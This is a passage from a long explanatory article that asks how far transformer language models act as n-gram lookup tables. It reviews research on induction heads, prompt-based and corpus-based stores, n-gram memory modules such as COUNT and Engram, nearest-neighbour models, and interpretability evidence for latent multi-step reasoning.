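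One direct way to test for an n-gram table in a model is to edit an entry. Oskin tried this by writing a new entry into a spare neuron of his own model, setting its input weights to recognise one token and its output weights to promote another. In one case, the second token's rank among predictions after the first rose from 578 to 1, while the loss on other text increased by only a quarter of a percent. When he added a threshold to keep the neuron inactive elsewhere, 75% of attempts met his criteria for success. This shows that a transformer can use a table entry someone writes into it, but not that ordinary training creates such entries.

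In Oskin's tests, existing components resembled table entries more in their outputs than in their inputs. When he amplified individual components in three of the outside models, the scores of the tokens that a component's output weights pointed to moved more than those of other components' tokens in 94–97% of cases, so the weights are a good guide to what a component promotes. On the input side, only 11–40% of neurons in the twelve models responded more selectively to particular tokens than 95% of random directions did, where chance alone would give 5%. The rest may respond to longer n-grams, to whole classes of words or to something that has no simple description in terms of tokens.

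## Can a store cover patterns that occur only in the prompt?

Every store described so far is built before the prompt arrives. But many texts introduce names and formats of their own and then repeat them. For example, if a form reads "Applicant: Zorvik Plandt. Age: 41. Signed: Zorvik", the next token should be "Plandt".

Both parts of the name are invented, and we treat each as a single token for simplicity. A corpus-built store has no row for "Zorvik", so it backs off to the empty context and returns a common token such as "the". Infini-gram's unlimited context doesn't help, because no ending of the text occurs in the corpus. A store built by recording the model's predictions for "Zorvik" alone also fails, because nothing in that input indicates that "Plandt" comes next. The model can complete the name when it receives the whole form.

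### How an induction head completes the name

The model can do this with two attention heads in different layers.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The residual stream at "Plandt" then also records that "Zorvik" came just before.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the final "Zorvik" compares the current token with the previous token recorded at each earlier position. The two match at "Plandt", so the head puts most of its attention there.
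3. The head copies the token from that position, which raises the score of "Plandt" as the next token.

These steps work for any pair of tokens. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, a 2024 paper, points out that the circuit doesn't rely on bigram statistics memorised in training and also works on unfamiliar strings. The circuit still does a kind of lookup, but the rows come from the prompt. The corpus-built store fails on the form because it lacks the relevant text, not because the prediction is difficult.

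Repeated sequences of random tokens are a good test for induction heads because memorised statistics don't help predict them. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) scores matching and copying separately, and finds several heads in GPT-2 small with high matching scores.

Some heads that pass this test also match text that is similar but not identical. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes one in a 40-layer model and illustrates it with lines such as "March lion: 0" and "red apple: 3". The label depends only on whether the line has a month or a colour, and an animal or a fruit. For "June fox:", the useful earlier line is "March lion: 0", although they share no words. An exact lookup would back off to the colon and return all four labels.

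### Adding a store counted from the prompt

The obvious remedy is a second store, counted from the prompt itself and updated after every token. In the example, this prompt-built store has a row for "Zorvik" with "Plandt" as its only candidate. A weighted average combines it with the corpus-built store:

P(token) = w × P_prompt(token) + (1 − w) × P_corpus(token)

If w is 0.6, "Plandt" gets a probability of about 0.60 and ranks first. But the same weight is too high after common words. If the prompt has used "the" only once, in "the applicant", the average gives "applicant" a probability of at least 0.60 after the next "the". The weight should therefore depend on the context, for example on the length of the match.

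Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) found in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that 31.7% of 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile completed an n-gram of at least two tokens that had already occurred in the same context window. A store built from the prompt would have each of those tokens among its candidates for what follows the latest token, but it couldn't predict the rest from an exact match. The 31.7% overstates what this store adds to one built from a corpus, because it includes common phrases such as "of the", which the corpus-built store could predict anyway.

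### A test on artificial languages

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of transformers with stores built from the prompt. It uses artificial languages generated from random automata with 4 to 12 states. Each state allows one to four next symbols, all equally likely. Each prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from one language. The test languages were absent from training, so only the prompt can show which symbols follow which.

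They compared the predictions of a 12-layer transformer with those of other predictors over the first 100 symbols of each test prompt.

| Predictor | Average total variation distance from the transformer |
|---|---|
| Learned weighting of prompt n-grams | 0.16 |
| 3-gram model of the prompt, with back-off | 0.21 |
| Algorithm that tries to infer the automaton | 0.31 |
| True probabilities of the language | 0.36 |

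The transformer was closer to the 3-gram model than to the truth, so accuracy alone can't explain the match, as it may when a model and a store agree on ordinary text. They may have matched partly because both had only the same short prompt to learn from. A two-layer transformer was closer to a 2-gram model (0.20) than to the 3-gram model (0.25).

The learned weighting starts from three distributions: what followed the last two symbols, what followed the last symbol, and how often each symbol occurred overall. A small neural network with one hidden layer turns these into a prediction and has no other access to the prompt. Since the 3-gram model can also use up to two symbols of context, the improvement from 0.21 to 0.16 comes from combining the counts better.

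This matters for the baseline because a store with a fixed back-off rule can underestimate how much of a model's behaviour the counts account for. The comparison is also fairer than Nguyen's method of choosing rules in hindsight, because the small network learned its weights by predicting text, without access to the transformer's predictions.

The disadvantage is that the small network is no longer a plain lookup. Suppose that in the prompt, "a" has followed the last two symbols three times and "b" once. A store gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. But in these languages all permitted continuations are equally likely, so 0.50 each may be a better guess. A network trained on many such languages can learn this, so its predictions may use information that the counts in the prompt do not contain.

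Akyürek and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attend to the previous symbol. The head in layer 5 attends to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols, which makes it an induction head with a longer context. The evidence for this is the head's attention pattern rather than a test of what happens when the head is switched off. In a separate experiment, building fixed heads of this kind into models with 340 million parameters reduced perplexity on ordinary text by up to 6.7%, so prompt n-grams are also useful outside artificial languages.

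### Mixing long and short matches

Akyürek and colleagues suspected that the transformer smooths its counts. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-grams*, show how an induction head can do this. They prove that a two-layer transformer can give each earlier position a weight that depends on how many tokens of its context match the current one:

weight = e^(β × number of matching tokens)

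β reflects the scale of the attention weights. Suppose the current context is "saw Mara", β is 2, and the prompt contains four earlier passages.

| Earlier passage | Matching tokens | Weight | Probability of its last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| saw Mara smile | 2 | 54.6 | 0.776 |
| met Mara yesterday | 1 | 7.4 | 0.105 |
| saw Tom leave | 1 | 7.4 | 0.105 |
| the old bridge | 0 | 1.0 | 0.014 |

With a β of 10, "smile" would get over 99.9%, and the head would behave like an exact lookup. If "saw Mara smile" were missing and β were 2, "yesterday" and "leave" would get 0.47 each. The head therefore backs off without a separate rule. Unlike ordinary back-off, it also uses "saw Tom leave", where the older token matches but the latest one doesn't. Nguyen's wildcards also allow this kind of match.

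Attention to a beginning-of-text marker is another form of smoothing. It adds the same small amount to every token's count. If a context has occurred only once, the token that followed it has a probability of 1 without smoothing. With a vocabulary of five symbols and one added to each count, that probability falls to (1 + 1) / (1 + 5), or 0.33.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences built from five symbols, where the next symbol depends on the last two and the probabilities are new in every sequence. In one version, contexts that ended in the same symbol had related probabilities, so partial matches were informative. A hand-built circuit with two adjustable numbers, one β for each symbol of context, predicted as well as fully trained transformers. The trained models, including one of standard design, showed the same attention patterns as the circuit. They copied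 the last two symbols in the first layer and spread their attention over full and partial matches in the second.

Some evidence points to the same behaviour in a much larger model. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral 7B on passages from four novels. For each earlier token, he counted how many of the tokens just before it matched the end of the text.

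| Length of the match | Attention, relative to the average at the same distance |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.71 |
| 2 tokens | 3.80 |
| 3 tokens or more | 4.6 |

Oskin considers this the same rule. However, the increase isn't strictly exponential, since the second matching token more than doubles the attention and further ones add only about a fifth. Induction is a small part of attention on prose. The token after the previous occurrence of the current token received 1.7% of the attention, excluding attention to tokens that heads use as a default when there is nothing to retrieve.

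An interpolated store would therefore be a fairer baseline for the prompt too than one that uses only the longest match.

### Matching by similarity

A looser match can also find passages with different words. In *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head*, Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2025) combine exact n-gram matching in the prompt with a neural measure of similarity. They report next-token accuracy up to 25 percentage points higher than that of earlier interpretable models. The 2024 version, Induction-Gram, added the same idea to infini-gram and gained up to 26 points.

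The similarity measure is a network trained to give two texts a high score if they lead to similar next tokens. It could therefore match "the puppy chased its" with "the dog chased its", which a plain store keeps in separate rows. But, as in Shalizi's comparison to a library search, a better similarity measure does more of the prediction itself.

The headline gain therefore combines a plain lookup in the prompt with the work of a network. It also depends on the corpus-built store in the comparison. In one test on the Pile, where Induction-Gram gained 20 points over infini-gram, the store came from a different corpus, OpenWebText. Such a store lacks much of the relevant text, which leaves more for the prompt to contribute. To separate the causes, one could compare three versions on the same tokens:

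- the corpus-built store alone
- the same store with exact matching in the prompt
- the same store with exact and similarity matching in the prompt

Only the last increase would be due to the similarity measure.

In a related comparison in Mistral 7B, Oskin selected 16 heads that copy from earlier occurrences of the current token and used them to choose one of those occurrences. Predicting the token that followed it raised top-1 agreement with the model by about 1.6 points over a fixed word-based predictor. He then replaced the heads with rules that use only the text. Choosing the occurrence with the longest matching context recovered a little over half of the gain, and a learned similarity over the previous eight tokens recovered about as much.

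This suggests that a similarity measure may add little when the choice is among occurrences of the same token. It could still help when the current token is new, a case that Oskin's comparison leaves out. The comparison also used one particular learned measure, and a better one might recover more.

In about four fifths of the cases where the heads were right and the longest match was wrong, the heads attended to an earlier occurrence of the current token that had none of the same tokens before it. After "said the", for example, they copied "sergeant" from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier, where "the" follows "to" rather than "said". The candidate was in the prompt, but a match on the preceding words would not have selected it. This is a small example of the difficulty with the disambiguation argument. Oskin didn't switch these heads off, so the comparison measures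 how well their attention predicts the model's answer, not how much the model depends on them.

### Learning from the prompt without copying

A model can also use the prompt to recognise what kind of text it is reading and then rely on what it learned in training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) separated this from counting by training two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. Each chain has ten states, and the next state depends only on the current one.

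Suppose state 3 usually leads to 7 in chain A and to 2 in chain B, and both chains are equally common in training. The prompt comes from chain A and has just reached state 3 for the first time. A prompt-built store has no row for 3, and a corpus-built store gives 7 and 2 similar probabilities. A model that uses the earlier transitions to identify chain A can predict 7. Averaging the two stores' predictions would not help, because neither store identifies the chain.

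Which method the transformers learned depended on the number of chains in training.

| Number of training chains | What the transformer learned |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | To recognise memorised chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | To count transitions with an induction head, then to recognise chains after more training |
| Above about 7,000 | To count transitions with an induction head |

The upper threshold is an extrapolation from how long the change took at smaller numbers. The lower threshold depends partly on competition between the circuits during training. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the induction head's learning without changing the network's architecture, the lower threshold roughly doubled.

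The recognition circuit averages information about all the transitions in the prompt into one vector, which later parts of the network use to select the right probabilities. When the researchers inserted the vector from a chain B prompt while the model processed a chain A prompt, the model predicted according to chain B. This is causal evidence that the vector identifies the chain, though only in small networks trained on artificial data.

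Sahin and colleagues tested whether the two abilities also separate on ordinary text. They trained two billion-parameter models on the same tokens from the Pile. For one model, they left out the loss on the 31.7% of tokens that completed a repeated n-gram, which removed most of the incentive to learn copying. That model was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences than the ordinary one.

Both models then attempted 34 tasks that require new answers, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word after a few examples. When none of the examples contained the correct answer, the model with less training in copying was more accurate on 26 of 28 tasks. It still had some heads that matched repeated tokens, but many of the strongest of these heads lowered the correct token's score. Learning to copy therefore seems less necessary for these tasks than researchers had assumed, at least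 in models of this size.

The prompt "France Paris, Japan Tokyo, Peru" calls for the answer "Lima", which doesn't appear in it. A store built from the prompt has no row for "Peru", and a store built from a corpus would return whatever usually follows "Peru", which is unlikely to be "Lima". The model can use the examples to work out that a capital should come next, but it learned Peru's capital in training.

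*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes ordinary induction heads, which copy individual tokens, from concept heads, which carry the meaning of whole words. It identifies concept heads by inserting a head's output into a new text and checking whether this raises the probability of later tokens in a word as well as the next one. Concept heads matter more than ordinary induction heads for tasks such as translation.

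## What happens when a model is given a store to consult?

Comparing a model with a store shows where their predictions match, but not whether the model uses any of its capacity for lookup. Researchers can test this by building a store into a model and training the two together.

If a model uses some of its layers to work out that "York" often follows "New", a store that supplies this should free those layers for other work. The model should then reach a lower loss with the same compute, and good predictions should appear in earlier layers. The direct gains should come at tokens that the store helps predict, such as the second half of a name. But the freed capacity could improve predictions anywhere, including on problems that no store can solve. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because gains on either recall or reasoning would fit it.

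### Counts added to the input

In October 2026, Magnusson and colleagues introduced COUNT, a method that gives a transformer a frozen table of n-gram counts to consult at every position.

1. It finds the endings of the text, from one to six tokens long, that are in the table, and takes the eight highest-scoring next tokens for each.
2. It represents each of these candidates by a vector, namely the row of the readout that the model uses to score that token.
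3. It multiplies each vector by the candidate's stupid back-off score, adds up the vectors for each ending, and averages these sums.
4. It adds the result to the current token's embedding before the first layer.

Suppose the only ending in the table is "loved to", with the candidates "play" (0.30) and "climb" (0.10). The added vector is then

0.30 × row("play") + 0.10 × row("climb")

The residual stream can carry this vector to the readout, where it raises the scores of "play" and "climb". The layers in between can also build on it, or cancel it if the rest of the text supports a different prediction. The table adds no learned parameters and is stored in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than GPU memory.

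Magnusson and colleagues trained models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. A standard transformer would need 46–89% more compute to match COUNT's loss on general text (57% more for the largest model). To match COUNT on 74 tasks that cover knowledge, code, mathematics, common sense and reading, it would need 6–56% more. The smaller gain on tasks makes sense if the table mainly helps with common phrases, but an average over 74 tasks doesn't show which abilities improved. The effect of model size is also unclear, because the three smallest models used a 17-gigabyte table and the others used the full 797 gigabytes.

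Several comparisons help to explain the gain.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the counts with the model's output instead of adding them to its input | Smaller gain |
| Learn a vector for each n-gram instead of using counts | Sometimes a similar loss, but with more learned parameters |
| Rescale a standard transformer's input as COUNT does, without the table | Higher loss at 760 million and 1 billion parameters |
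| Use contexts of up to three tokens instead of six | Higher loss |

These controls do not rule out that some of the gain comes from additional data. The table's counts come from all of Dolma 3, a mix of about 6 trillion tokens, but the 1-billion-parameter model trained on at most 51 billion, less than a hundredth as much. A table counted only from the model's own training tokens would separate the effect of the extra data from the effect of consulting a table.

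Training a model with the table's rows shuffled would also help, but Magnusson and colleagues do not report doing this. They did change the table after training, by counting new tables from mathematical, biomedical and legal text and mixing each with the original, giving the new table a weight of a quarter. Loss on tasks from the matching field fell in all three cases. Accuracy rose on average in mathematics and law, but results were mixed in biomedicine. The trained model must therefore be using what the rows contain. They could also shrink the table more than tenfold and still beat a standard transformer.

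### Engram and Lngram

Engram, a module that Cheng and colleagues developed at DeepSeek, stores learned vectors instead of counts. At two layers of the network, it takes the last two and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capitalization. A fixed formula, called a hash function, converts each n-gram into a row number. Different n-grams can get the same row number, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each n-gram length, which makes two n-grams unlikely to share every row.

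The retrieved vectors depend only on those few tokens. To decide how much of them to use, the model calculates a gate, a number between 0 and 1:

gate = σ(q · k / √d)

Here q is the model's current vector, k is a vector computed from the retrieved ones (both rescaled to a standard size), and d is the number of entries in each. σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. If q · k / √d is 3, the gate is 0.95 and almost all of the retrieved information enters the residual stream. If it is −3, the gate is 0.05 and very little does. Since q already contains information from earlier text, the gate can suppress a retrieved vector that doesn't fit that text.

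Cheng and colleagues show gates that open at the end of names and fixed phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way", but they chose to display the gates that best matched this pattern. A gate also can't disambiguate by itself, because it only turns the whole retrieved vector up or down. Any choice among continuations has to happen in later layers.

Their main comparison uses mixture-of-experts models, which contain many feed-forward networks ("experts") and use only a few for each token. They removed 17 of 72 experts from a model with 26.7 billion parameters and used the freed parameters for Engram. In smaller models, the best split gave Engram 20–25% of the parameters that are idle at any given token. Even with 60% of those parameters in Engram's tables, loss was about as low as without Engram, but it rose when the tables took more.

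Cheng and colleagues' ablations, which removed or moved parts of the design, suggest that both lookup and context matter. A single module worked best at the second layer, which is early enough to save work but late enough for the gate to use some earlier text. Removing the gate was among the most damaging changes. Giving some of the table's capacity to four-token contexts made the results slightly worse, probably because it left less room for shorter, more frequent ones.

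*Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tokens in the lookup with symbols derived from the model's vectors. It multiplies the vector at each position by a learned matrix and records whether each resulting number is positive. Each group of four yes-or-no values forms one of 16 symbols. For each group, Lngram looks up the symbols from the last two positions and from the last three in a table of learned vectors, then gates the results as Engram does.

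In Lngram, similar contexts, such as "the dog chased" and "the puppy chased", could in principle share rows. But the model computes the symbols, and they can reflect text from far outside the last three positions. A gain from Lngram is therefore weaker evidence about n-gram lookup than a gain from COUNT.

In models with 2 billion parameters, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 51.5% without a store, 52.3% with Engram and 52.9% with Lngram. One of the larger gains was on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, where accuracy rose from 24.4% to 26.2%. Guessing would give 25%, so this is little evidence of improved knowledge. Lngram's average gain over a model without a store fell from 1.4 points to 0.4 when the models trained on four times as much text. With 8 billion parameters, the gain was 1.0 point. Zheng and colleagues calculated statistical significance for the first comparison,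 but they accounted only for the choice of test questions and not for variation between training runs, so a second run might give a different result.

### Do layers reach their predictions earlier?

Cheng and colleagues use the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" to illustrate the work that a lookup table could save a model. In an earlier study they cite, a model's vector at "Wales" represented the country in the first layers, then the title, and the person only at layer 6. Looking up the last few tokens could supply much of this information at once.

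The logit lens showed that the early layers' predictions were closer to the final ones in models with Engram than in models without it. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, showed that layer 5 of the Engram model was most like roughly layer 12 of the model without it. Zheng and colleagues found a smaller shift of two to three layers in the middle of their network.

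The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so the CKA result is more persuasive. But Cheng and colleagues measured CKA at the last token of named entities, where a table of short n-grams should help most. The shift could be much smaller at other tokens. And even if the vectors are similar, the saved layers may not do anything useful.

Zheng and colleagues tested this more directly by removing one of their model's 24 layers. The 23-layer model with Lngram averaged 52.1%, compared with 51.5% for the full 24-layer model without a store. The shorter model did worse on two of the five benchmarks, including MMLU, where both models scored below chance. This suggests that a table can replace roughly one layer in a small model, but the difference is small and comes from a single run.

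### Gains on recall and reasoning

If Engram only supplied stored associations, tests of factual recall should improve most. The results for the models with 26.7 billion parameters are different.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about people, places and works) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
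| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 2.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |

The study's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, which is actually the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that Engram frees the model's layers for reasoning. This is plausible, but the model with Engram also has a slightly lower loss, and models with lower loss tend to do better on most tests. Many reasoning questions also require some knowledge. To test their explanation, one would compare models with the same loss and see whether the one with Engram still reasons better.

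They did this for long texts by stopping the Engram model's training early, when its loss matched the other model's, and then training both to handle texts of 32,768 tokens. The Engram model was better at finding several facts hidden in a long text (97.0% against 84.2%) and at following chains of variable assignments (87.2% against 77.0%). A store of two- and three-token contexts can't make these long-range connections itself, so this is good evidence that the store left more attention for them. These results don't show that it did the same for the reasoning problems in the table above.

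Switching Engram off after training had almost the opposite effect. The model's score on TriviaQA fell from 50.7 to about 15, or 29% of the original, but it kept 93% of its score on C3, a test of reading comprehension. The TriviaQA drop overstates how much knowledge is in the tables, because the rest of the network was never trained to work without them. A model trained without Engram scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, so an ordinary model can evidently store most of these facts elsewhere. When tables are available during training, the model comes to depend on them for facts it could otherwise have learned in its experts.

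### When the table makes no difference

Not every model uses such a table. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) trained two language models with a hashed n-gram memory like Engram's, and both learned to close its gates. Deleting the larger model's 1.77-billion-parameter memory changed the loss on new text by less than 0.001 nats. Vollmer released both models without the memory.

The difference may come from the rest of the network. Most of Vollmer's layers are Mamba-2 blocks, which first combine information from four neighbouring tokens. The early layers could therefore work out local patterns with little computation, so a table would not add much. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, may also explain the difference. Vollmer discovered that the training program had ignored the chosen optimiser and used another, and warns that every conclusion about the architecture depends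 on the one that ran.

A gain may also have little to do with the table's contents. In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) adapted Engram to a transformer that generates images piece by piece. A version with a fixed table of random numbers scored almost as well as one with a learned table on the usual measure of image quality, so they attribute most of the benefit to the additional path through the network.

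A random table can still help, because it gives each n-gram a recognisable label, and later layers can learn what the label means. There was also little benefit to explain in the image experiments, since every version with Engram scored worse than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. Testing a random table on text would still be valuable, because it would show how much of Engram's gain comes from the stored vectors and how much from knowing which n-gram has just occurred.

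### Nearest-neighbour models and overlapping text

Nearest-neighbour language models, such as the one Geng and colleagues tested, are an older way to combine a model with a store. They average the model's prediction with what followed similar contexts in a corpus. The model needs no further training, but that means it can't learn when to ignore the store.

*KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) examined this method with a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text. The store lowered perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, yet it improved the predictions for only 42% of tokens. Both results are possible because the store had a fixed weight of 0.25. If the store gives the correct token no probability, the token keeps three quarters of the model's probability, and the loss rises by 0.29 nats. If the model gives the token 0.05 and the store gives it 1, the weighted average is 0.29, and the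 loss falls by 1.75 nats, enough to offset the increase from six tokens to which the store gives no probability.

The lower perplexity didn't produce better writing. Three professional editors and English teachers compared texts generated with and without the store, and preferred the version without it 51% of the time.

*Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) found that the store made predictions of rare tokens worse, even though a small model has had little chance to learn them. Retrieval may also account for less of the average gain than it seems to. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of that gain without retrieval, by combining two of the model's internal vectors.

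When retrieval does help, it is often because the store contains nearly the same text as the test text. In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the store without any passage that shared eight or more consecutive words with the test text. These are the perplexities.

| Test text | Model alone | With full store | With overlapping passages removed |
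|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 |
| Books | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 |

Removing these passages eliminated about three quarters of the gain on Wikipedia but only 15% on books, which repeat each other less. The removal also took out about 200 words around each match, so some of the lost gain may have come from related text rather than exact repetition.

*Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in RETRO, a model that retrieves whole passages and processes them along with the text. The gain from a passage correlated more strongly with the number of tokens it shared with the text to be predicted (0.49) than with its similarity in meaning (0.33). Perplexity was 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 when passages were ranked by meaning, and 8.95 when they were ranked by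 shared words. Infini-gram's largest gain, on Enron emails, probably also depended on overlapping text.

These studies used small models, and most are several years old. In COUNT, a newer study, Magnusson and colleagues tried the same counts at the model's input and at its output. Averaging them with the output, as nearest-neighbour models do, helped less than adding them to the input, and training the model with the averaging in place brought no further improvement. When the counts are added to the input, the model's layers can combine the store's candidates with the rest of the text and correct the bad ones. The larger gain from this version suggests that this processing matters, although the two versions also used different numbers of context lengths.

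### From models with a store to ordinary models

The gains from COUNT and Engram show that a table can take over some of a model's work, but not that an ordinary model does that work by lookup. Similarly, a pupil who solves more problems when given a printed multiplication table had presumably been spending effort on multiplication, but may have done it by repeated addition rather than by recalling a table.

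Cheng and colleagues claim that ordinary models use their early layers to reconstruct a lookup table. The evidence fits this claim, but it also fits other accounts. The ordinary model might compute general features of a phrase that happen to make its continuation predictable, and a table could supply the same result without computing those features. COUNT's table also contains information from text the model was never trained on, so the ordinary model can't have been looking that information up.

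The share of a model that a table can replace also does not measure how much of an ordinary model is lookup. The TriviaQA results suggest that training with a table changes what the rest of the network learns, so a model trained with one may divide its work between lookup and other computation quite differently from an ordinary model. Vollmer's result is equally hard to interpret, because a model that gains nothing from a table may do no lookup, or may already do it so efficiently that a table saves nothing.

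Some models are now built with an n-gram store. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram modules in two of its layers, so it contains a table indexed by n-grams. The presence of this table doesn't establish how much the model's predictions depend on it.

A better test for ordinary models would check whether a table can replace part of what they compute. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with a table of continuations counted from the training text and one without, and search both for bigram subnetworks. If the ordinary model's subnetwork serves as a lookup table, the model with the table should depend less on its own subnetwork, so removing it should do less damage. If both models depend on their subnetworks equally, the subnetworks are probably doing something that the table can't replace.

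## Which behaviours can a store not account for?

An n-gram store with a fixed n can't use any token more than n-1 places back, however much text it is trained on, so it fails whenever the right continuation depends on a token before that.

### Dependencies longer than the context

Suppose a text opens with "(" or "[", continues with a run of the letter "a", and ends with the matching bracket. If both kinds of text are equally common, no store with a fixed n can predict the closing bracket better than chance once the run is too long for the n-gram to include the opening bracket.

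1. Make the run at least n-1 letters long. The last n-1 tokens before the closing bracket are then all "a", whichever bracket came first.
2. The store looks up only these tokens, so it uses the same row for both texts. Let p be that row's probability for ")" and q its probability for "]". Their sum is at most 1.
3. The average loss on the closing bracket is −½(ln p + ln q). This is lowest when p and q are both ½, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A predictor that keeps track of the opening bracket has a loss of zero.

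The store's top token is therefore right at most half the time. Increasing n doesn't solve the problem, because a store with a larger n fails in the same way on a longer run.

A store can fail to close a bracket correctly when the opening bracket is more than n−1 tokens back, because its state is just the last n−1 tokens. Having a finite number of states doesn't alone cause this failure. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a store has at most V^(n−1) full-length contexts, but a machine with one state for "(" and another for "[" would close every bracket correctly.

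No machine with finitely many states can correctly close brackets nested to every depth. If a machine with m states reads separate texts of one opening bracket, two opening brackets, and so on up to m+1, at least two of the texts must leave it in the same state. It will then continue those texts in the same way, although they need different numbers of closing brackets.

English has similar dependencies. "The key to the cabinets in the old offices upstairs" needs "is", while "The keys to the cabinets in the old offices upstairs" needs "are". The last eight words are identical, so a store limited to eight words of context can't get both right. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) uses an example of this kind, in which making the verb agree with the nouns closest to it would give the wrong form.

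Infini-gram has no fixed n, so the proof doesn't apply to it. However, its match would have to reach back to "key", so the whole phrase would have to occur in the corpus. A phrase with six places that a writer can fill with any of 100 words has 10^12 versions.

A transformer with a limited context window also has a formal limit, but it can learn a rule from a small fraction of the cases. Parley tested this with artificial grammars of eight symbols, which build a sentence in three rounds, each replacing every symbol with two or three others. The task was to predict a sentence's last token from all the others. The test used only 27-token sentences, in which every symbol had expanded into three. The grammar allows about 10^16 of these, and in one version of the experiment they made up only about one in 8,000 training sentences.

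GPT-2-style transformers trained on sentences from an artificial grammar first learned to predict from the last one or two tokens. Their loss on new sentences then fell in steps, each corresponding to learning a higher level of the grammar. A store could match only short fragments of these sentences, so it can't account for the later steps. However, the grammar is tiny and its rules are random, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary text requires this kind of prediction.

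### An intermediate answer that isn't in the text

A prediction can also depend on an intermediate step that the text never mentions. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", a person would normally think of Texas first. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for this intermediate answer inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

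Researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They used the original model's attention patterns and traced which features activated which others. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which, together with features for "capital", activated features that promote "Austin".

This trace describes the imitation, which only approximates the model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the trace by changing the corresponding activity in the model itself.

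| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | The "Texas" features weaken, and the model names another state capital |
| Suppress the features that promote capitals | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The most informative test replaces the model's representation of Texas with one of California. The model's answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, even though the text still mentions Dallas. A store that looks up continuations by the wording of the question would still return Austin, so the result shows that the model uses its representation of the state to choose the city.

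A model could still do either step by lookup, retrieving "Texas" for "Dallas", then "Austin" for "Texas" and "capital". But an n-gram store can look up only the tokens in the prompt, and "Texas" isn't one of them. The experiment therefore rules out an n-gram store as an explanation of the whole prediction.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar intermediate step in a medical example. The prompt described a pregnant patient with the symptoms of pre-eclampsia but didn't name the condition. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the features for pre-eclampsia, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits another possible diagnosis.

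The intermediate can also be a word the model has not yet written. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break between the two lines. Suppressing them there and adding features for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but doing the same at other tokens had no effect. An n-gram store has no entry that represents a word planned for later in the text.

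*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports related evidence from another model, Gemma-2-27B. When prompts pair a place with its country's capital, as in "Lausanne, Bern", a small number of attention heads identify the country, even though the prompts don't name it.

These cases show that such steps occur, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the Dallas example, they found a "shortcut" alongside the route through Texas.

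### Could the answer have been in the training text?

Shortcuts are a serious problem for two-step questions. Dallas and Austin often appear together in text about Texas, so a model could associate them without using the state. Another common test question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, just from knowing that she is American.

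One remedy is to remove questions whose subject and answer occur together in the training text. This is difficult with a corpus of trillions of tokens and impossible if the corpus is secret. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts instead. For example, they taught models that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born.

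They created 693 pairs of linked facts and trained the models on each fact separately. For 450 pairs, the training also included the two-step question, so that the models could learn how to answer such questions. They then tested the models on the two-step questions for the other 243 pairs.

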